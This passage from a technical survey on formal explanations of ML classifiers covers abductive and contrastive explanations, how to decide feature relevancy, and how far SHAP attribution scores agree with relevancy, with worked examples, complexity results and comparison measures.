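- If changing either operand alone would change the result, the cost is the lower of the two operands' costs.
- If only one of them would change the result alone, the cost is that operand's cost.
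- If both have to change together, the cost is the sum.

One should test single changes first, because in 0 OR 0 changing both operands also changes the result.

The second pass works downwards with a count of the other features that have to change, starting from 0. If an operand can change the result alone, it receives the count unchanged. If both operands have to change, each receives the count plus the number of features that must change to flip the other. An operand that plays no part receives no count, and the features below it have responsibility 0. A feature that receives count k has responsibility 1/(k + 1).

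Take (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) at (0,1,0,0), with output 0.

1. In the first AND, only x1 can change the result alone, so the cost is 1. In the second, x3 and x4 must both change, so the cost is 2. Either AND can change the OR, which therefore costs 1.
2. Going down, both ANDs receive the count 0. In the first, x1 keeps the count 0 and x2 receives nothing. In the second, x3 and x4 each receive 0 plus the other's cost of 1.

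The responsibilities are 1, 0, 1/2 and 1/2. This matches the CXps, which are {1} and {3,4}.

The algorithm doesn't apply to the usual formula for the three-feature classifier, because x1 occurs in it twice. Changing x1 affects both halves of the formula at once, so one can't calculate a result for each half separately and add the two.

### Which inputs count as possible

So far, a sufficient set has had to guarantee the output for every combination of the other features' values, including combinations that may never occur. Restricting the guarantee to fewer inputs can change which features are relevant. The relation between AXps and CXps holds under any such restriction, because its proof doesn't assume that all combinations are possible. A fair test should use the same inputs for relevancy as for the scores, and the exact SHAP scores defined earlier average over all combinations.

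One reason to restrict the combinations of feature values is that some are known to be impossible. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of a classifier that decides which students to interview based on which of four courses, L, K, P and A, they took. For a student who took only P and A, the only AXp over all combinations consists of L, P and A. But P is a prerequisite for A, so every possible student who took A also took P, and the explanation can leave P out. Gorji and Rubin prove that for every AXp over all combinations, there is an AXp under the constraints that is at least as general, and they present this as a way to eliminate redundancy.

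In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2023) show that constraints can also add explanations. Both of their examples have two features and exclude the input (1,0), so x1 can be 1 only if x2 is 1. For example, x1 could stand for "pregnant" and x2 for "woman". The instance being explained is (0,0).

| Classifier | AXps over all inputs | AXps without (1,0) | Effect |
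|---|---|---|---|
| x1 OR x2 | {1,2} | {2} | feature 1 becomes irrelevant |
| NOT x1 | {1} | {1}, {2} | feature 2 becomes relevant |

For the OR, x2 = 0 now guarantees that x1 = 0, so x2 alone is enough to determine the output. The second classifier ignores x2, but x2 = 0 still guarantees its output, because someone who isn't a woman can't be pregnant. Feature 2 becomes relevant because flipping this classifier's output requires changing x1 to 1, and the only possible input with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1. The only CXp is therefore {1,2}.

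Cooper and Amgoud call the explanation {2} logically correct but superfluous. It might well satisfy a patient who wants to know why a rule about pregnancy doesn't affect them. But it is a poor result for checking attribution scores, because a method that correctly gives zero to a feature the classifier never uses would fail the test. In another of their examples, the classifier uses only the last of n features, but a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least about half of the others are 1. If all the features are 1, all n are relevant, including the n − 1 that the classifier never uses, and the number of AXps grows exponentially with n.

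To fix this, they compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. For NOT x1, the explanation {1} covers (0,0) and (0,1), whereas {2} covers only (0,0). Only {1} remains, so feature 2 is irrelevant again. Finding explanations that meet this condition is computationally harder.

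When nobody can analyse the classifier as a whole, one can require the guarantee to hold only for a sample, such as the training data. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this is equivalent to an artificial constraint under which no other inputs exist. They illustrate it with the formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND x4) and a sample of six inputs:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
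| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At (1,1,1,1), the AXps over all inputs are {1,2} and {3,4}, so all four features are relevant. In the sample, both inputs with x1 = 1 have output 1, so {1} is enough and the AXps are {1} and {3,4}. Feature 2 is irrelevant here only because the sample has no input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Adding (1,0,0,0), which has output 0, would make feature 2 relevant.

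Explanations based on a sample are fast to compute. With m inputs and n features, checking whether a set is sufficient takes on the order of m × n steps, and finding an AXp takes on the order of m × n². Such explanations work for any classifier one can run, and Létoffé and colleagues use them for complex models. But they can contradict each other. In the table, x1 = 1 guarantees the output 1 and x4 = 0 guarantees the output 0, yet the input (1,1,0,0) meets both conditions. AXps over all inputs can't conflict in this way, since the classifier would have to give two outputs for the same input.

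A third restriction keeps only inputs near the instance, say those that differ from it in at most k features. If an input is within this limit, so is every input that changes only some of the same features. For Boolean features, the remaining CXps are therefore the original ones with at most k features. By the link between responsibility and CXps, a feature is then relevant within distance k exactly when its responsibility is at least 1/k.

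A limit on distance connects the definitions in the first table. At distance 1, the relevant features are those that can flip the output on their own. As the distance grows, features with lower responsibility also become relevant. At distance m, where m is the total number of features, every feature that belongs to an AXp over all inputs is relevant. In 1 OR 1, neither feature is relevant at distance 1, but both are at distance 2. Unlike the constraint on pregnancy, a limit on distance can never make an irrelevant feature relevant, because a limit that allows a change also allows every part of that change.

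One can also keep all the inputs but require the guarantee to hold for almost all of them rather than all. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) extend prime implicants in this way. A set of features is then sufficient if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. This is the original definition when δ = 1 and every combination of the other features can occur.

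For the three-feature classifier at (1,0,1), with all combinations equally likely and δ = 3/4, {2} is sufficient because three of the four inputs with x2 = 0 have output 0. Without feature 2, even fixing both x1 and x3 gives output 0 only half the time. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {2}, and feature 1, which was necessary under the strict definition, becomes irrelevant. A tester who adopts this version has to justify both the threshold and the probabilities.

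Under the weaker guarantee, adding features to a sufficient set can also make it insufficient. At (1,1,1), holding x3 at 1 gives the output 1 with probability 3/4, but holding x1 at 1 as well lowers this to 1/2, because the classifier then outputs the value of x2. So {3} is sufficient but {1,3} is not. Dropping features one at a time also no longer reliably finds a minimal set, because a set may contain a much smaller sufficient set even when removing any single feature makes it insufficient.

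## Working out which features are relevant

For a classifier small enough to write out as a truth table, the sufficiency function σ can be used to determine which features are relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva tabulate σ for the instance and check, for each feature, whether holding it fixed ever changes σ.

One can compute σ for all sets together instead of searching the inputs again for each set. One first marks each set Y for which changing exactly the features in Y flips the output, which only rearranges the truth table. Then, for each feature in turn, one marks every set that contains it if the same set without it is already marked. The marked sets at the end are the weak contrastive explanations, so σ is 0 for the complement of each marked set and 1 for every other set. With m features, this takes m × 2^(m − 1) steps, about 10 million for 20 features and 16 billion for 30. Huang and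 Marques-Silva put the practical limit for a truth table at 30 to 40 features.

### Finding one abductive explanation

Checking every set of features is impractical for larger classifiers. An algorithm can find a single AXp in one pass by starting with all the features and removing each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. It keeps a feature when the set without it is insufficient. Later steps only shrink that set, which cannot make it sufficient, so the feature is still needed at the end. This takes m sufficiency tests, one per feature.

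Each test asks whether some input agrees with the instance on the remaining features but has a different output. The way to answer this depends on the classifier:

- In a decision tree, look at every path that ends in a different output. The set is sufficient if each of these paths requires a value that conflicts with one of the held features.
- In a monotonic classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the output. It is enough to run the classifier twice, once with all the free features at their lowest values and once with all of them at their highest. The set is sufficient exactly when the two outputs agree.
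- For most other models, write the model and the condition "the output is different" as a list of constraints, and pass them to a solver. This is a program that either finds an input meeting all the constraints or proves that there is none.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys the solvers in use. SAT solvers, which work on true/false formulas, suit random forests, where the output is decided by a vote among many decision trees. Boosted trees add up numerical scores, so they need MaxSAT solvers, which also maximise a weighted total. For neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints on both whole and real numbers.

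The AXp found depends on the order in which the features are tested. At (1,1,1) in the three-feature classifier, testing features 1, 2 and 3 in that order gives the AXp {2,3}, and the reverse order gives {1,2}. The first result proves that features 2 and 3 are relevant but doesn't settle whether feature 1 is. One AXp can never show that a feature is irrelevant, because an irrelevant feature must be absent from every AXp. Trying every order would find all the AXps, but 10 features can be ordered in more than 3 million ways.

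Sometimes, however, a little extra work settles which features are relevant. If every feature in the AXp is necessary, any other AXp would have to contain all of them. Minimality forbids this, so there is no other AXp and the remaining features are irrelevant. At (1,0,1), dropping features gives the AXp {1,2}. Both features are necessary, so feature 3 is irrelevant. For Boolean features, checking necessity takes one run of the classifier for each feature in the AXp.

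### Listing all the explanations

When the check fails, one can look for the other AXps. The duality between AXps and CXps gives a way to list both kinds together without repeating any:

1. Choose a set S that shares a feature with every CXp found so far and contains none of the AXps found so far.
2. If S is sufficient, reduce it to an AXp. This AXp must be new, because S contained none of the old ones.
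3. If S is not sufficient, the features outside S form a weak contrastive explanation. Reduce this to a CXp, which must also be new, because S has a feature in common with every old CXp and none with this one.
4. Stop when there is no such S left.

Both lists are then complete, because a missing AXp would itself be a permitted choice of S, and so would the set of features outside a missing CXp. At (1,1,1), one can choose the empty set, {2}, {1,2} and {2,3} in turn, which gives the CXps {2} and {1,3} and then the AXps {1,2} and {2,3}. Any further choice would have to contain feature 2 and either feature 1 or feature 3, so it would contain a known AXp.

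The method also works outside machine learning. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) lists all the explanations for the decisions of finite automata, simple machines that read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One automaton in the paper rejects "accc" but accepts "bccc", which changes the first letter, and "abcd", which changes the second and fourth. If the four positions are the features, the CXps are {1} and {2,4} and the AXps are {1,2} and {1,4}, so the third letter is irrelevant.

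Létoffé and colleagues point out that, given a complete list of either AXps or CXps, finding the relevant features takes time proportional to the length of the list. The two lists can differ greatly in length. Take 40 features in 20 pairs, and a classifier that outputs 1 if every pair has at least one feature at 1. When all the features are 1, each pair is a CXp, so there are 20 CXps. Each AXp consists of one feature from each pair, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, AXps. The 20 CXps are enough to show that all 40 features are relevant. A search for relevant features can also stop as soon as every feature has appeared in some explanation.

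### Reading the answer off a decision tree

In a decision tree, the CXps are easy to find because each one comes from a path. For example, suppose a tree tests x1 first and has seven paths. The instance (1,1,1,1) follows the first path and has output 1.

| Path | Output | Features that must change to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 1 | |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | {2,3} |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | 0 | {2,4} |
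| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 | 1 | |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 1 | |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | 0 | {1,2,3} |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 | 1 | |

Only the three paths to output 0 matter. For each, the last column lists the features whose required value differs from the instance's. Changing these features is enough to flip the output, and any input with output 0 must follow one of the three paths, so every CXp appears in the column. The set {1,2,3} is not minimal because it contains {2,3}, so the CXps are {2,3} and {2,4}.

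The AXps are the minimal sets that share a feature with both CXps. Feature 2 is in both, and a set without it needs features 3 and 4, so the AXps are {2} and {3,4}. This matches the tree. If x2 is 1, the output is 1 whichever way the first test goes. If x3 and x4 are both 1, the tree cannot output 0.

Features 2, 3 and 4 are relevant and feature 1 is irrelevant. This differs from the set of features on the path that the instance follows, which tests x1 and x2 but never reaches x3 or x4. Feature 1 does affect the tree's output for some inputs, since (1,0,1,0) has output 0 and (0,0,1,0) has output 1.

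The relevant features are those that occur in at least one remaining CXp, so they can be found without computing the AXps. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that this takes on the order of n × T² steps for a tree with n features and T nodes. They also extend the method to numerical features, and to more than two classes by relabeling each leaf as "same class as the instance" or "different class". In their example, a tree recommends films by duration, rating, year and whether the film is historical. For a non-historical 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85, the AXps are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}, so whether the film is historical is irrelevant.

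### Asking about one feature

Often a tester only needs to know about one feature, for example because an attribution method has given it a surprisingly high score. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) avoid listing the explanations by searching for a witness, a sufficient set that contains the feature and becomes insufficient without it. Every AXp inside such a set must include the feature. The witness need not be minimal, so checking a candidate takes only two sufficiency tests.

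They give two ways to search. The first is for d-DNNF circuits, which are Boolean circuits with three restrictions: NOT applies only to single features, the parts of an AND share no features, and the parts of an OR are never true at the same time. With some features fixed and the rest free, one pass from the bottom of the circuit to the top determines whether it can output 1. A single feature can supply the value its place in the circuit requires if it is free or already has that value. An OR can be true if any of its parts can. An AND can be true if all of its parts can, because they share no features and the choices that make one part true cannot interfere with another.

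If the instance has output 0, a set is sufficient when this pass shows that output 1 is impossible. Huang and colleagues write the pass as a logical formula, with an extra variable for each feature recording whether it is held or free. The formula includes two copies of the circuit, one requiring the held features to guarantee the output and the other requiring that guarantee to fail once the feature in question is freed. A SAT solver then finds a witness or proves that none exists. For an instance with output 1, they use a circuit for the opposite function.

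The second way works for any monotonic classifier, even one whose inner workings are unknown. A SAT solver proposes a set that contains the feature, and two runs of the classifier test whether it is sufficient. There are three possible outcomes:

- The set is insufficient. All its subsets are insufficient too, so future proposals must include at least one feature from outside it.
- The set is sufficient, but not without the feature. It is a witness, and the feature is relevant.
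- The set is sufficient even without the feature. The same is true of every larger set, so future proposals must leave out at least one of the set's other features.

If the solver runs out of proposals, the feature is irrelevant. One of their examples has four features and outputs 1 if at least two of the first three are 1. Suppose all four are 1 and the question is whether feature 4 is relevant. The proposals {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4} are insufficient, and {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4} remain sufficient when feature 4 is removed. These six tests also rule out {4} and {1,2,3,4}, the only other sets that contain feature 4, so feature 4 is irrelevant. For feature 1, the proposal {1,2} is a witness, so the search can end there.

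### How hard the question is

Complexity theory classifies questions by how the work grows with the size of the input, which here is the description of the classifier. A question is in P if some method always answers it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that one can check in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence takes much longer. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

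| Classifier | Is a set sufficient? | Is a feature relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| d-DNNF circuit | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Monotonic classifier | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Any Boolean formula | hard | complete for the second level |

Deciding whether a feature is relevant is easy for decision trees because a tree has no more CXps than paths. A d-DNNF circuit can use the same part in many places, so even a small circuit can have too many CXps to list in practice. The problem is still in NP for these circuits, because two quick tests are enough to check a witness.

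Huang and colleagues show that deciding whether a feature is relevant is also as hard as anything in NP by turning the standard NP-complete problem into a question about relevancy. That problem asks whether some assignment of truth values meets every condition in a list, where each condition is an OR of requirements such as "a is true" or "b is false". Their classifier has a separate feature for every requirement in the list, plus a switch. In the instance being explained, all the requirements are met and the switch is on. With the switch on, the output is 1 if every condition has at least one met requirement. With the switch off, the output is 1 if the met requirements contradict each other, for example by including both "a is true" and "a is false".

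A sufficient set must therefore include at least one requirement from each condition. If these requirements contradict each other, the output is 1 even with the switch off, so the set does not need the switch. The set does need the switch if the requirements are consistent. The switch is therefore relevant exactly when one can pick a requirement from every condition without a contradiction, and such a choice is a solution to the original problem. A quick method for deciding relevancy would thus solve every problem in NP quickly.

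For Boolean formulas in general, even checking the evidence is hard. Confirming that a set is sufficient requires showing that every input that agrees with the instance on that set has the same output, and there can be exponentially many such inputs. Whether a feature is relevant is thus a question of the form "is there a set such that, for every input, ...", which is typical of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP. Huang and colleagues proved that relevancy for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks is no harder than this level, but left open whether it is as hard.

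Small changes to the question or the classifier can move the problem into a different complexity class. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that deciding whether a decision tree has an AXp containing several given features at once is NP-complete, although the question is easy for one feature. Checking whether a feature is necessary is easy for any classifier that has Boolean features and runs quickly. In 2025, Capdevielle and Cifuentes listed relevancy as an open problem for ordered binary decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees but let paths merge and test features in the same order on every path.

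Although the question is NP-complete, answering it can still be practical because SAT solvers often handle large formulas quickly. Arenas and colleagues designed a query language in which users can ask for relevant features directly. They prove that, when sufficiency is easy to test, a fixed query needs only a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, however large the classifier is, though each call can still take a long time. NP-completeness also means that, as Huang and Marques-Silva note, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features of d-DNNF circuits unless P equals NP.

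### How far exact methods reach

In 2022, Huang and colleagues tested their first method on 11 circuits from a subfamily of d-DNNF, with between 183 and 513 features. For each circuit, they checked whether one random feature was relevant in each of 100 random instances. The average time per check was below 25 seconds for every circuit, but the slowest check took almost 16 minutes. Between 85% and 100% of the features checked were relevant, so these averages may understate the time needed to prove that a feature is irrelevant, which requires ruling out every candidate instead of finding one witness.

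They tested the second method on five monotonic neural networks, with 200 questions each. The average time per question ranged from 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, and the longest question took 40 seconds. Here only 35% to 74% of the features were relevant, so the method also had to prove many irrelevant. Running the networks took at least 97% of the time, and the solver never made more than 291 proposals.

For tree ensembles, finding a single AXp is now routine at moderate sizes. In November 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions of boosted-tree models on a laptop, using 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. The models had 50 trees per class, each with a depth of at most three or four. Finding an AXp took 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds, and every run finished within the five-minute limit. Listing all the smallest CXps, together with every altered input that each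 one allows, was much harder, and 428 of the 3,755 runs exceeded the limit. Even a finished run would not have settled relevancy, because a relevant feature may occur only in larger CXps.

Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, obtain complete lists by doing most of the computation in advance. They convert the forest into a circuit for each class, then use the circuits to derive all the AXps and CXps of any instance. They did this for 19 datasets with 4 to 34 features and forests of 9 to 100 shallow trees. The table shows some of the results, with averages per class for the conversion and per instance for the rest.

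| Dataset | Features | Trees | Conversion | AXps | Time to list AXps | Time to list CXps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 4 s | 1 | under 0.001 s | under 0.001 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,228 s | 3.5 | 0.03 s | 0.01 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 3,155 s | 40 | 1.3 s | 0.3 s |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 512 s | 132 | 7.4 s | 1.1 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 455 s | 761 | 77 s | 2.9 s |

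The conversion can take most of an hour, but the same circuit can be used for every instance of its class. After that, determining relevancy takes seconds even in the hardest case, because only the CXps are needed. These forests are small, however, and the conversion requires a lot of computation with as few as 16 trees when there are many features. Published averages can also leave out the difficult cases. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026), which lists explanations with a different kind of solver, reports random-forest results only for the instances where the solver finished the list.

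Methods for neural networks are further behind. Ignatiev and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 neurons, on each of their 21 datasets. Finding a CXp, and then an AXp for the altered input, took 0.31 seconds on average, but the largest network had only 1,121 parameters. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) acknowledges that the tests behind provable explanations "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". Its method greatly reduces the number of tests, but only for networks that handle each feature separately and add up the results.

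Methods for larger networks usually provide weaker guarantees. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), a set of features counts as sufficient if it guarantees the output for inputs within a small distance of the instance. The method then drops features one at a time, as before. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) scales to networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, trained to resist small changes to the input. It also relaxes the definition of an explanation to allow for features that the verifier, the program that tests sufficiency, cannot resolve. Both methods produce one explanation at a time, so neither can establish that a feature is irrelevant.

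### When the exact answer is out of reach

A tester who cannot finish the computation should sort features into relevant, irrelevant and undecided. Listing explanations until time runs out proves that the features in those explanations are relevant. The others are undecided, and counting them as irrelevant would create false disagreements with the attribution scores.

Time limits can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the solver times out on one of the tests while dropping features to find an AXp. Keeping the tested feature guarantees that the final set is sufficient, but the set may no longer be minimal. If the solver proved that removing a feature made the set insufficient, that feature is relevant, since the set before the removal was a witness. A feature kept only because the solver timed out is undecided, even though it appears in the final explanation.

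Even without a solver for the model, one can prove relevancy by running the classifier, provided that the features are Boolean. The first step is to find an altered input with a different output, by random search or with an adversarial attack. If this input changes k features, one then runs the classifier on every input that changes some but not all of them. A set of changes is a CXp if it flips the output and no smaller set within it does. With k = 10, this takes 1,022 further runs.

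A more systematic version tries every change of up to, say, three features, which takes 166,750 runs for a classifier with 100 features. Like any search with a limit on distance, it never marks an irrelevant feature as relevant, but it finds only the features with a degree of responsibility of at least 1/3 and leaves the rest undecided.

Other shortcuts can make a relevant feature look irrelevant, or an irrelevant one look relevant. One is to test sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. Another is to train a small decision tree to imitate the classifier and work out relevancy for the tree. The answer is exact for the tree, but the tree and the classifier may differ on the inputs that determine whether a feature is relevant.

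Someone who only wants to test an attribution method, not explain a particular large model, can avoid the difficulty by choosing a classifier whose relevant features can be computed exactly. Huang and Marques-Silva did this by training decision trees on public datasets and converting them into d-DNNF circuits, for which they could also compute exact SHAP scores. Any error found on such a tree is certain to be real, but a method that makes none there may still make errors on a large network.

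## Measuring how far scores agree with relevancy

Attribution scores are numbers and relevancy is a yes/no label, so a tester needs a rule for comparing them. The strict rule is that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant. A more lenient rule is that every relevant feature should rank above every irrelevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva focus on ranking when they study the SHAP tool, because a user who only wants to know which features matter most doesn't need exact values.

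### The exact scores of the three-feature classifier

To compute the exact SHAP scores of the three-feature classifier, one first needs the average output φ for every set of held features.

| Features held | φ at (1,0,1) | φ at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2} | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| {3} | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| {1,2} | 0 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 1/2 | 1 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 1 |

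With the same weights as before (1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3), the scores at (1,0,1) are:

Sv(1) = 1/3 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 1/2) = −1/4

Sv(2) = 1/3 × (1/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 1/2) = −3/8

Sv(3) = 1/3 × (3/4 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = 1/8

The scores add up to −1/2, as they should. Features 1 and 2 have negative scores because holding them lowers the average towards the output, which is 0. Feature 3 is irrelevant but scores 1/8, all of which comes from the two sets that leave x1 free. For those sets, the average includes rows in which the classifier copies x3. Once x1 is held at 1, adding feature 3 doesn't change the average.

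The same calculation at (1,1,1) gives 0, 3/8 and 1/8. All three features are relevant there, yet feature 1 scores zero:

Sv(1) = 1/3 × (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6 × (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = 0

Holding x1 raises the average by 1/4 if x2 is already held and lowers it by 1/4 if x3 is already held, and the two changes cancel. So a feature can score zero even though it sometimes affects the average.

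Huang and Marques-Silva point out that a sufficient set of features never contributes to another feature's score. With the set fixed, the model's average output already equals the output being explained, so fixing another feature cannot change it. Every non-zero contribution therefore comes from a set that doesn't guarantee the output, and it counts even if adding the feature doesn't make the set sufficient.

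### Eight ways to disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva defined four kinds of conflict, issues I1 to I4. Marques-Silva and Huang extended the list to I7 in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), and I8 came later. In the table, i is an irrelevant feature and r is a relevant feature for the same instance, and |Sv(i)| is the absolute value of i's score.

| Issue | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | Sv(i) ≠ 0 for some i | an irrelevant feature gets credit |
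| I2 | \|Sv(i)\| > \|Sv(r)\| for some i and r | an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one |
| I3 | Sv(r) = 0 for some r | a relevant feature gets no credit |
| I4 | Sv(i) ≠ 0 and Sv(r) = 0 for some i and r | I1 and I3 together |
| I5 | \|Sv(i)\| > \|Sv(j)\| for some i and every other feature j | an irrelevant feature ranks first |
| I6 | Sv(i) × Sv(r) > 0 for some i and r | an irrelevant and a relevant feature have the same sign |
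| I7 | I2 and I6 for the same i and r | the irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one of the same sign |
| I8 | Sv(i) ≠ 0 for every i and Sv(r) = 0 for every r | all the credit goes to irrelevant features |

The instance (1,0,1) has only issue I1, since feature 3 has the smallest score and the opposite sign to the rest. The instance (1,1,1) has only I3.

The issues overlap, so adding up those found in an experiment would count some errors several times. I2 implies I1, because a score with a larger absolute value than another cannot be zero. I4 implies I1, I2 and I3. Huang and Marques-Silva prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that I5 implies I2, because every instance of a non-constant classifier has a relevant feature, and under I5 an irrelevant feature ranks above it.

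I8 is the worst for a user who reads the scores from the top down, because the scores direct attention to exactly the wrong features. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features and numerical outputs. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, the output is 3/2 if x2 is 1 and −1/2 if x2 is 0. At (1,1) only feature 1 is relevant, but its score is 0 and feature 2's is 1/4. Fixing x1 at 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 on its own, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if x2 is already fixed at 1, and the two changes cancel. They can cancel only because one of the averages is above the output being explained. That is impossible when a true/false classifier outputs 1, so a lone relevant feature always gets a non-zero score in that case.

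I5 is nearly as bad, because the first feature the user examines is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Huang illustrate it with a four-feature decision tree that outputs 1 when x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other features is 1. At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0, and changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone flips it, so these three are necessary and feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has a score of 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each.

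In I4, an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant feature has a score of zero, so a user who discards features with a score of zero would lose the relevant feature and keep the irrelevant one. In an example from the *Refutation* paper, the classifier computes x1 AND x2 when x3 = 0, and outputs either x1 or x2, depending on x4, when x3 = 1. At the input (0,0,1,1), the irrelevant feature 3 scores 0.083 and the relevant feature 4 scores 0.

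I2 varies more in seriousness, since the two scores may be almost equal or far apart. I7 is the same error in cases where the sign does not set the irrelevant feature apart. I3 alone is worse than I1 alone, because I3 hides a feature, while I1 only gives the user one more to check, at the bottom of the list. I1 is also so common among small Boolean functions that finding it reveals little about a particular classifier. I6 matters least and mainly shows that irrelevant features cannot be identified by their sign.

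Marques-Silva and Huang regard all the issues as problematic, but single out I2, I4, I5 and I7 as proof that the relative importance of features is misleading. That agrees with the ranking here, except that they don't rank these four against each other.

### Graded measures

The issues show whether an error occurred. Published comparisons also measure how large the disagreement is, and some of these measures need a graded reference instead of a yes/no label. The degree of responsibility can serve as this reference, since it is zero for the irrelevant features and no others.

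**Wrongly ordered pairs.** Huang and Marques-Silva count the pairs of features that the SHAP tool and the exact scores put in different orders. To test relevancy, one counts only pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant feature, and a pair is wrong when the irrelevant feature ranks higher. These wrong pairs cause I2. Six features form 15 pairs and ten features form 45, so the share of wrong pairs is easier to compare across classifiers than the number. The measure doesn't reflect where in the ranking an error occurs. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore also check whether irrelevant features appear among the K highest scores, or relevant ones among the K lowest, with K = 2 for six features and K = 3 for nine or ten.

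**Exact top-k overlap** is the share of instances whose k relevant features are exactly the k features with the highest scores. Tritscher and colleagues used it for their synthetic datasets. Apart from ties, an instance fails exactly when it has issue I2. One misplaced feature out of ten counts as much as a complete reversal, and an instance where every feature is relevant passes whatever the scores are.

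**Rank-biased overlap.** This compares two rankings and gives more weight to the top. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define the agreement A(d) at depth d as the number of items that both rankings have in their first d places, divided by d. Then

RBO = ((1 − p) / p) × Σ A(d) × pᵈ, summing over the depths d = 1, 2, 3, ...

The number p, called the persistence, lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the rankings. Létoffé and colleagues set p to 0.5 and stop at depth 5, arguing that people can only take in a few features. Agreement then has a weight of 1/2 at depth 1, 1/4 at depth 2, and so on. Two rankings with different first features cannot score above 1/2, even if they differ only by swapping two features of nearly equal importance. Because the sum stops early, two identical rankings score 31/32 (0.97), or 15/16 (0.94)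 with only four features, so a reader who expects a perfect match to score 1 would underrate them.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence.** This compares the sizes of the scores as well as their order. One first rescales the scores and the reference so that each list is non-negative and adds up to 1. If P and Q are the two lists and M is their average, then

JSD = 1/2 × Σ P(i) log(P(i)/M(i)) + 1/2 × Σ Q(i) log(Q(i)/M(i))

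A term with P(i) or Q(i) equal to 0 counts as 0. With logarithms to base 2, the result ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no feature in common. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues chose this measure because it allows zeros, which are unavoidable when irrelevant features have responsibility 0.

The next table shows all four measures for the exact SHAP scores of three instances, using absolute values. The last two measures use responsibility as the reference. Rank-biased overlap is calculated over all the features with p = 0.5 and averaged over the possible orders of tied features.

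| | (1,0,1) | (1,1,1) | Four-feature tree at (0,0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | I1 | I3 | I1, I2, I5 |
| Wrong pairs | 0 of 2 | no pairs to compare | 3 of 3 |
| Top-k overlap | perfect | perfect | fails |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Best value any ranking could get | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

All the order-based measures give the two three-feature instances the best possible result, even though an irrelevant feature receives credit in one and a relevant feature receives none in the other. Only the divergence detects these errors.

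But the divergence also penalises differences unrelated to relevancy. Suppose a method gives the features at (1,0,1) scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. It correctly identifies feature 3 as irrelevant, yet its divergence from responsibility is 0.15, worse than the 0.10 of the exact SHAP scores, because features 1 and 2 have equal responsibility. The size of the divergence therefore doesn't show whether a method respects relevancy.

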